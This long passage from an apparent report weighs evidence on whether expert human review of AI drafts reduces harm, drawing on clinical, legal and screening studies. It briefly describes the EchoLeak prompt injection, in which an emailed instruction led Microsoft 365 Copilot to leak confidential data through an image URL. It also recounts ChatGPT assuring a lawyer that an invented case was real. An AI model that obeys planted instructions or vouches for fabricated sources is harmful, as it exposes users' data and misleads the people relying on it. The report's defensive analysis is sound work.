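Developers often expect the time AI saves on writing to make up for the time spent on review. The Seoul physicians' median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds per note when they edited AI drafts, but they had written notes for the same cases by hand an hour earlier, so familiarity may explain some of the gain. Reviewing the Google system's work took doctors about 40% less time than full consultations by text had taken in an earlier study. In Kyoto, doctors using AI were about a minute faster on summaries and a minute slower on referrals, but neither difference was statistically significant.

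Studies of everyday use are less favourable. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system for ten months while AI drafted replies to their patients' messages. They used only 19.4% of the drafts they were shown. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never received a reply, so staff had more text to look at for no benefit. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without.

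When staff reject most drafts, checking the rejected ones can take more time than the accepted ones save. Of every 100 drafts, staff accept about 19 and save 24 seconds on each. They lose time overall if they spend more than about six seconds on each of the other 81, which is barely enough to read the first two sentences.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) studied why so many drafts need work. They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians from a hospital's messaging system, used 144,000 to train models, and scored drafts on test sets of 100 to 300 messages. On one set, drafts from three small open models without special training contained, on average, only 26% of the content in an expert clinician's reply. Just 7% of the drafts' content matched anything in that reply. A clinician who wanted to send the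 expert's version would have to delete nearly all of the draft and add most of the expert's content.

The AI drafts left out some important content. In an example from Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she was still nauseous. The AI draft suggested changes to her diet, while her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A new training method cut the estimated editing by 26%, but the drafts still had little in common with the clinicians' replies.

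These percentages probably overstate the editing needed, because a clinician might send a good reply that differs from the one an expert would have written. The researchers also estimated the editing from the texts rather than timing anyone. But their result fits the wider evidence. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, reviewed 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found low use in real clinics, a near-universal need for edits and inconsistent time savings.

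Skipping the review to save time would be dangerous, however. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better. But at a 7% rate, 1,000 drafts a day would include 70 dangerous ones, and reviewers who caught 80% of those would still let 14 through.

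### Reviewing only some of the outputs

A developer who can't have every output reviewed can send reviewers only the outputs that seem most likely to be wrong. The share of errors caught then depends on both the selection and the reviewers. If the selection picks out 45% of the errors and reviewers catch 80% of those, they catch 36% of all errors.

Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, tested several ways of selecting what to review. A language model read the treatment histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decided at each change of drugs whether a new stage of treatment had begun. Clinicians had already judged the same drug changes, so the researchers could simulate how much review each method would need to leave no more than 5% of patients with an uncorrected error. The last column shows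 how long reviewing each share would take for 1,000 outputs, at three minutes per output reviewed.

| How the system selects patients for review | Share it has to send to reviewers | Hours per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% | 41 |
| Lowest confidence, according to the model | 62.2% | 31 |
| Weakest record in earlier reviews | 44.6% | 22 |
| Perfect knowledge of which are wrong | 29.8% | 15 |

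The most successful practical method learns from the reviewers. It groups similar changes of treatment and counts how often clinicians have overturned the model's decision in each group. If they have overturned e of n decisions, the estimated chance that the next one is wrong is:

**(e + 4π) / (n + 4)**

π is a starting estimate that matters less as reviews accumulate. If π is 0.2 and clinicians have overturned five of ten decisions, the estimate is 5.8/14, or about 41%. The system then multiplies together the chances that each of a patient's decisions is right, and sends clinicians the cases with the lowest products. The method worked well here partly because the errors were concentrated. Changes involving a transplant made up 8.7% of all changes but 34% of the model's errors. The method would help less in an application whose errors are scattered or whose outputs are too varied to group.

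If experts review only the answers in which a model shows low confidence, they miss its confident errors. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three small open models questions about companies' financial reports, repeating each question eight times. One of them, Qwen3-8B, got 30% of the answers wrong, and in nearly two-thirds of those cases it gave the same wrong answer every time. A rule that sent only inconsistent answers to a reviewer would have missed all of these. The share was only about an eighth for Llama-3.1-8B, so developers have to measure it for the model they use.

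When Wang's reviewers could check only 20% of Qwen's answers, they saw 20% of the errors if the answers were chosen at random and 37% if they were chosen by asking Qwen whether each answer was true. Choosing answers with a detector based on the model's internal activity raised this to 45%. Even this method, the best of the three, left more than half of the errors unreviewed, and it requires access to the model's internals that developers who rent a model usually don't have.

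Automatic scores can fail to identify which documents need expert review. In *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists corrected English machine translations of German radiology reports. One translation had turned a term for increased sclerosis, a hardening of tissue, into "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. On the 30 reports that all eight had read, no automatic method reliably identified the translations that needed review. A model trained on the radiologists' corrections was moderately good at finding the passages that most of the radiologists had changed. Such software is better used to highlight passages for a reviewer who reads the whole report than to decide which reports can skip review.

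The likelihood of an error is also not the only reason to review an output. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on how likely an output is to be wrong, how much harm it would do, whether a reviewer could put it right and what the review would cost. One way to combine these is:

**value of a minute's review = probability of error × harm × chance that the reviewer fixes it ÷ minutes needed**

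Suppose an email has a 10% chance of an error that would cost $50, and a contract summary has a 1% chance of one that would cost $50,000. The reviewer would fix either error 80% of the time, but the email takes one minute to check and the contract summary takes 20. On average, each minute of review saves $4 on the email and $20 on the contract summary, even though the email is ten times as likely to be wrong. Review does not help if the reviewer could not recognise an output's errors, however risky the output is, so such outputs need a different safeguard.

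Whatever rule selects outputs for review, someone also has to check a random sample of the outputs it leaves out. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a project that did this with facts a model extracted from clinical trial plans. Experts checked the 40 items on which the model was least confident and agreed with it on 35. They also checked 24 random items from the rest and agreed with it on all of them. However, at 95% confidence, 24 results without an error still allow an error rate of almost 12% among the unchecked items. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 results without an error.

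## When expert review does not lower risk

Qualified reviewers can read every output and still approve most of the errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to check AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each one, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

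The earlier law-firm example assumed that reviewers catch 80% of harmful summaries. If they caught 30%, 14 of the 20 would get through each month instead of four, and the expected harm would rise from $20,000 to $70,000. A law firm can't infer its own catch rate from four errors in a simulation, but those errors are a good reason not to assume a high rate.

### Automation bias

People trained to use AI can still show automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.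 These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, their scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower.

Physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, so the result combines how often they looked at it with how often it misled them. A reviewer who has to read every draft might do better or worse. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial can't establish whether the course helped, because all the participants had taken it. There was also no group without AI, so it is unclear whether physicians with the flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

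*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect among radiologists. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

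| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages don't transfer directly to text, because judging an image is different from checking a summary against a contract, and the readings had no consequences for any patient. The gap between the columns also overstates the damage from wrong suggestions, because it includes the help that radiologists got from correct ones.

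Errors were far more common in both studies than they would be in a product fit for release. They appeared in half of the cases for the affected physicians and in 30% of the main set of mammograms. This could bias the results in either direction. People who keep seeing errors may become suspicious and catch more than they would at work, but researchers may also plant unusually convincing errors. The studies show that experts are susceptible to bad advice, but they do not provide a catch rate that a developer could use in the formula for expected harm.

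Reviewers can also agree with a wrong answer because they would have reached it on their own, not because of automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, and doctors who could not see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. Some cases mislead both people and models, and these shared errors are the hardest for reviewers to catch.

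Other studies found less deference. *Black Box Warning* cites one in which clinicians accepted an incorrect automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. They caught a much larger share of errors than participants in the study of patient messages did. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* discusses a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied rather little on AI overall. In that paper's own experiment, the participants, who were mostly nursing staff, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting them less than the correct ones.

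*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also reports a randomised trial with real patients. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This suggests that the doctors had not copied the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show that they would have noticed a wrong one.

The variation is probably due partly to how hard outputs are to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as checking becomes more difficult. The stated source of the advice may matter less. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Marking a draft "written by AI" is therefore unlikely to protect against automation bias by itself.

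### Rare errors

If an application makes one harmful error in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who reads 50 a day will see one about every 20 working days. People are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

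Quick approval is partly a reasonable response to experience. Suppose that an odd phrase appears in 90% of harmful contract summaries and 9% of good ones. If one summary in ten is harmful, a summary with an odd phrase has about a 53% chance of being harmful, so it is worth opening the contract to check. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the chance is only about 1%, and a busy lawyer who keeps finding nothing wrong soon stops checking. When an error gets through, the lawyer may not hear about it for years, so quick approval seems to work every time.

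A better model still reduces harm, but by less than its error rate suggests. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 20 get through. A new model cuts the harmful outputs to ten, but the reviewers pay less attention and catch only half, so five get through, a quarter as many as before. A developer who assumed that reviewers still caught 80% would expect only two to get through.

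Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, an opinion paper, that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones and also makes them complacent. The first effect could reduce the second. If a selection rule sends reviewers a tenth of the outputs and these contain 45% of the errors, errors are 4.5 times as common in what they read as in the outputs overall, which could make them more alert.

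### Errors that are invisible in the text

A reviewer can pay full attention to a draft and still be unable to see what is wrong with it, and omissions are the clearest example. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 study in which ten professional mammogram readers examined 60 cases, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. For cancers the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely.

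The same readers became better at dismissing false alarms. Where the tool had wrongly marked something in a healthy breast, they correctly cleared 39% of cases with the tool and 21% without it. A mark gave them something specific to examine, but nothing drew their attention to what the tool had missed. The sample was small and the researchers had chosen a set with many AI errors, but the same thing could easily happen with a contract summary. A lawyer will check the clauses it mentions and may not think about a renewal clause it leaves out.

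Expert reviewers can miss an invented reference because it looks like a real one. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and submitted cases that did not exist. A colleague had signed the filing after checking its flow and grammar, but had not looked up the cases. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. The court imposed a $5,000 fine.

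In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), false citations also got past a judge. The husband's lawyer in a divorce case prepared an order that relied on two nonexistent cases, and a Georgia trial court issued it, refusing to reopen the divorce. The wife pointed out the fictitious cases on appeal, and the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeals court suspected that generative AI was the source but could not be certain. The wife's side may have noticed what the judge missed because it had a strong reason to look up the cases.

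By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public list had recorded hundreds of court decisions involving material invented by AI. These cases show that professional duties and the threat of a fine are not enough to make every lawyer check their filings. The share of false citations that lawyers catch is unknown, because nobody counts the ones they remove before filing.

Expert reviewers can miss faults that appear only across many outputs. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals used before any independent evaluation. A later study found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not see this pattern because they saw one patient at a time. Language models can have similar faults. If a chatbot gives large hospitals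 fuller guidance than small clinics, each answer may look good to a reviewer who never compares the two.

### When the model is better than the reviewer

Expert review seems less likely to add knowledge that the application lacks now that models can outperform experts on some tasks. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians on difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, kept to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test any of these explanations.

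*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, also found that, across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform the people alone when they were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Newer trials show that AI can help physicians, but they do not settle whether physicians improve on the AI. In the Spanish simulation, AI assistance raised the share of consultations in which doctors included the right diagnosis in a list of up to three from 62.3% to 74.6%. The unassisted doctors could not use any reference material, which probably made the benefit look larger. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 physicians on rare blood diseases.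 Less experienced physicians improved with a model's help, but specialists did not improve significantly. When the model's suggestions left out the right diagnosis, physicians' performance often stayed the same or got worse. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis that found working with language models may help on some tasks, with substantial uncertainty.

None of this proves that a hospital should remove its doctors. The model in the GPT-4 trial received a complete written case, whereas someone has to examine a real patient and decide what to ask. A score for diagnostic reasoning also gives no measure of how much harm the errors would do. But the better the model is, the more the errors that reviewers introduce matter. If all errors are equally serious, review reduces their number only when:

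**catch rate × error rate > spoiling rate × (1 − error rate)**

The spoiling rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers make wrong. Suppose an application gets 80 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong. Reviewers fix 30% of these, or 24, but spoil 5% of the 920 correct ones, or 46. Errors rise from 80 to 102. To break even, reviewers could spoil no more than 2.6% of the correct diagnoses. If the application got only ten of the 1,000 wrong and reviewers still fixed 30% of them, the limit would fall to 0.3%. Where some errors are much worse than others, the developer should weight them by severity, since catching one fatal overdose may outweigh many needless changes.

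Reviewers may also lose skill through using the application. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4%. Other changes could explain some of the fall, so this is only preliminary evidence. If the effect is real, a catch rate measured in the month of launch could be out of date within the year.

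### Harm that review comes too late to prevent

Expert review can prevent only harm that would happen after the review. If a lawyer pastes a confidential contract into a tool that is not allowed to store it, the breach occurs before there is a summary to check. A reviewer who reads a summary containing another client's data has already seen data that should not have been disclosed.

Sometimes displaying the draft is enough to cause harm. In 2025, the security company Aim Security described a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve that email and put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software would then request the image, sending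 the data to the attacker before the employee read the answer. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Preventing such leaks requires limiting what data the application can reach and where it can send it, and testing those limits.

### Reviewers without time or authority

An organisation can also appoint a reviewer but leave them no time to review. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The software was not a language model, but reviewing a language model's output this way would be just as ineffective.

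Employers may also cause this problem unintentionally. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft reply may take a physician longer than writing one. If a clinic schedules more appointments in the hours it expected to save, its physicians may have to rush.

Authority is harder to measure than time. Anthropic requires reviewers to have authority, but having it formally may not help a junior employee much if they have to explain every rejection to a manager and never an approval. A developer can look for this problem by comparing how long rejections and approvals take.

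### Ben Green's argument

Weak review could do more harm than no review if it leads people to accept an application they would otherwise reject. Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they commonly allowed officials to use algorithms in important decisions as long as a person oversaw the algorithms. But the evidence suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement therefore provides little protection, while making it easier to justify using a faulty or controversial system. It also shifts responsibility from the people who chose and built the system to the employee who approves its outputs.

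The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Doctors may already be in a similar position. Sánchez notes that a doctor might be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. He cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

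Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm, rather than simply remove the person. An agency should first have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and that evidence supports any human oversight it relies on. The public or its representatives should then be able to review and approve the proposal.

People sometimes oversee algorithms well. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families and did not depend on the score alone. This is good evidence against the claim that oversight always fails, but it is compatible with Green's demand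 for evidence in each case.

Another reply is that imperfect review is better than none, which is true if the law firm would use the tool anyway. At a catch rate of 30%, its reviewers still stop six harmful summaries a month. But if the firm would have rejected the tool without review, 14 harmful summaries a month now get through that the tool would not have produced, though lawyers working without it would still make some mistakes of their own. Whether review helps therefore depends on whether it changes the decision to release the tool. It is most likely to change that decision where the rules accept review in place of other evidence, as the American exemption for decision-support software can.

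Defenders of human oversight also say that someone identifiable should answer for a decision, and that people affected by it should be able to talk to a person. Both are good reasons to involve a human, even one who catches few errors, but they do not make it fair to blame that person for every failure. The lawyers in *Mata* could have looked up the cases in a few minutes, so they deserved the fine. But if a doctor has ten seconds to approve a plausible dose and cannot see the patient's records, most of the blame for a mistake belongs to whoever set up the review.

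Green's demand for evidence is also persuasive when applied to private developers. They rarely need public approval, but they can measure what share of errors reviewers catch before relying on the review.

### Which remedies work

Some of the best direct evidence supports having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in a series of classroom situations. When the AI's advice was misleading, those who recorded their own answer first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

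Half of the advice in Yan's experiment was misleading, which makes judging first look more valuable than it would be in most products. If the one-point loss on good advice is real, judging first reduces total errors only when more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. It is therefore most useful where catching a serious error matters more than the overall score. The participants were trainees answering multiple-choice questions, so a developer should test the method on its own reviewers before relying on it.

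Planting test errors is the most useful way to help reviewers catch rare errors, because it both keeps reviewers alert and measures how many errors they catch. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people find rare ones. The law firm could remove an important clause from one summary in 50 and tell the lawyer afterwards whether they noticed it. If lawyers caught 35 of 50 planted omissions, their catch rate for such omissions would probably be between about 56% and 81%.

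The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the test will overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The software must also remove them before anything reaches a client. Counting reviewers' edits can't replace this test because, as Sánchez points out, an edit rate near zero could mean either that reviewers approve carelessly or that the model is accurate.

Linked sources make checking faster. A link to each case would have exposed the invented cases in *Mata* within minutes, and a program can check that a case exists before a lawyer sees the draft. But a real source may not support the statement attached to it. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search and cite real documents, still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Those tools have probably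 improved since, but reviewers still have to open the links. Links also can't reveal a missing clause, so a contract summary still needs its list of omitted clauses.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than its diagnosis. The researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors.

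Their other results make that conclusion doubtful. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard answer, so the reasoning hardly helped them reject bad advice. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, at 80% compared with 75%. In cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. Lists of five possible diagnoses did worse than either of the other formats. Radiologists who saw them followed the model's wrong first choice 80% of the time when its explanation was also wrong.

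Visual explanations may not help much either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. A developer should therefore include an explanation only if tests show that reviewers reject more errors with it.

Confidence signals did better in a trial by the Lahore group that ran the study of AI-trained physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a coloured light signalling confidence in each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher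 than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Three models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour of the light. According to the trial registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy and green only if it was 100%. This should work well when the other models detect the error, but it could do harm when they all share it, because a reassuring light would then accompany a wrong answer. Models may also detect planted errors more easily than their own. Developers should therefore test the signal on real mistakes and check how reviewers respond when it is wrong.

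A second reviewer helps most when the two people miss different errors. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. But suppose half of the errors are obvious and both reviewers always catch them, while each independently catches only 20% of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 68%, at twice the cost of one reviewer.

Two reviewers can also each rely on the other to catch errors. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it in a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong in some way. The retired judge handling the dispute wrote that the brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he looked up the cases. A second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first one's decision,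 or have a different task, such as checking only the citations.

A program can sometimes provide the second check. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 105,000 women. Reading with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Finding a suspicious area in an image is a narrower task than checking a legal brief, but a developer who can't afford two reviewers could try using a program to search the source for anything the output left out, then have one reviewer check what it finds.

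## Deciding how much testing and review an application needs

The formula for expected harm is most useful when the factors conflict, as when one application has higher stakes and another has more users. The table compares four invented applications using illustrative figures. Severity is measured relative to a bad haiku, so a bad contract summary, with a severity of 100, does 100 times as much harm.

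| Application | Uses per month | Probability of a harmful output | Severity | Harm per month, no review | Catch rate 30% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku generator | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 | – | – |
| Contract summariser | 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 200 |
| Drafter of replies to patients | 50,000 | 1 in 200 | 50 | 12,500 | 8,750 | 1,250 |
| Companion chatbot | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | – | – |

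The haiku generator and the companion chatbot each produce ten harmful texts a month, but the chatbot does 1,000 times as much harm. Before review, the patient-reply drafter does the most harm of the four applications. It does less harm than the chatbot once clinicians catch more than 20% of its errors, though at 30% the two are still close.

Dividing by the number of uses changes the order and puts the summariser first, with an expected harm of 1 per use without review and 0.1 if reviewers catch 90% of failures, compared with 0.001 for the chatbot. Harm per use matters for the limit that even a small product should meet, while harm per month shows where further testing would prevent the most harm. Halving the chatbot's failure rate, for example, would prevent 5,000 units of harm a month.

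### Choosing the tests

Because the terms are multiplied together, the term with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values adds the most uncertainty. The developer should usually test that term first, unless all of its plausible values would lead to the same decision.

Even if the haiku generator's failure rate were 100 times higher than assumed, the expected monthly harm would be only 1,000. The assumed severity is more doubtful. If one of the ten harmful haikus encouraged a suicidal user, and that harm were scored at 1,000, the monthly total would rise from 10 to 1,009. The developer would therefore learn more from testing a few hundred requests about self-harm or humiliating a named classmate than from testing another 100,000 ordinary ones.

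Suppose a test of the summariser on 1,000 contracts finds ten harmful summaries. The failure rate is then probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, a range of less than fourfold. If the lawyers' catch rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, they could miss between 10% and 70% of harmful summaries, a sevenfold range. Measuring the lawyers' catch rate is therefore a better use of money than testing another thousand contracts.

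The developer should measure lawyers' errors separately for each type of clause, because an overall average would not show a law firm which clauses its lawyers still misjudge. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) did something similar with people checking whether debt cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. AI help raised their average accuracy by 6.0%, but cut errors about the debtor's address by 48% and errors about the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt by 62%.

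The patient-reply drafter needs to be tested on real messages without affecting patients. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Johns Hopkins University that ran 6,941 messages from 497 patient accounts through a language model without touching live medical records. The model cost at most about 4.4 cents per message, or roughly $300 in total, so almost all the expense of such a test is clinicians' time. Some drafts were long and generic and did not address the patient's concern, but the researchers did not measure how often.

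The messages came from older adults and were relevant to dementia, so a developer with a wider audience would need other messages. The software that removed personal details also hid some drug names, which could have made the drafts worse than they would be in actual use. A developer should check for missing details like these before blaming the model for a poor draft. The developer should also include extra messages where a bad reply would be dangerous, such as those about chest pain or a new medicine.

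The companion chatbot's failure rate is the least certain number in the table. As with the nursing aid's questions about real patients, testing the dangerous messages separately requires far fewer tests. Suppose that almost all the serious harm happens to people in crisis, who send 1 message in 2,000. A failure rate of 1 in 500 on those messages would produce the assumed overall rate of 1 in 1,000,000, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 1,500 tests without a failure instead of 3 million. The developer could have specialists write those test conversations, then monitor live use for dangerous situations the specialists did not think of.

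### Multiplying the factors or using the worst one

A simpler rule would rate breadth, stakes and audience size as low, medium or high and let the highest rating set the amount of testing. It would put the haiku generator in the top class with the companion chatbot because a million uses a month would rate as high, even though the generator's expected harm is a thousandth of the chatbot's.

Engineers in other fields use worst-factor rules, but they usually apply them to the possible harms or to the parts of a system, and don't treat a large number of users as equivalent to a severe harm. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) has American agencies rate the effect of losing each of a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability as low (limited), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic). The system's overall rating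 is the highest of the three.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, sorts software into three classes by the harm it could cause. In simplified form, Class A software can't injure anyone, Class B software could injure someone but not seriously, and Class C software could kill or seriously injure someone. According to the Johner Institute, which advises medical device makers, a whole system takes the highest class of any of its components. A draft of the next edition would reduce the three classes to two.

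The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) also considers the worst case. It recommends "Enhanced" documentation if a flaw in any one function could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, where "probable" excludes only purely hypothetical risks. The manufacturer then submits detailed test results for the software's individual units and how they work together, as well as for the complete system.

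*AC 25.1309-1B*, US Federal Aviation Administration guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, combines severity with probability by setting a lower permitted probability for each more severe kind of failure.

| Class of failure | Example of the effect | Permitted probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
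| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

This is close to multiplication, but the FAA limits how much a low probability can offset the severity of a failure. Designers have to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and the failure must not be catastrophic. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, how rigorously it has to be developed depends only on how severe its failure would be. Language models can't be tested exhaustively either, so this part of the FAA's approach is a good precedent for them.

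Multiplying the factors shows where effort does the most good. If clinicians catch 30% of the drafter's errors, raising that to 60% would prevent 3,750 units of harm a month, while making the haiku generator perfect would prevent ten. A worst-factor rule doesn't allow this comparison, and it gives the developer no credit for a lower failure rate. It can also put so many products in the top class that the class no longer helps set priorities.

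The argument for a worst-factor rule is that people can usually judge severity before running any tests, while their estimate of the probability may be little more than a guess. If the companion chatbot's developer guessed 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 1 million, the expected harm would fall from 10,000 to 100, though the chatbot would be no safer. A rule based on severity would still require serious testing.

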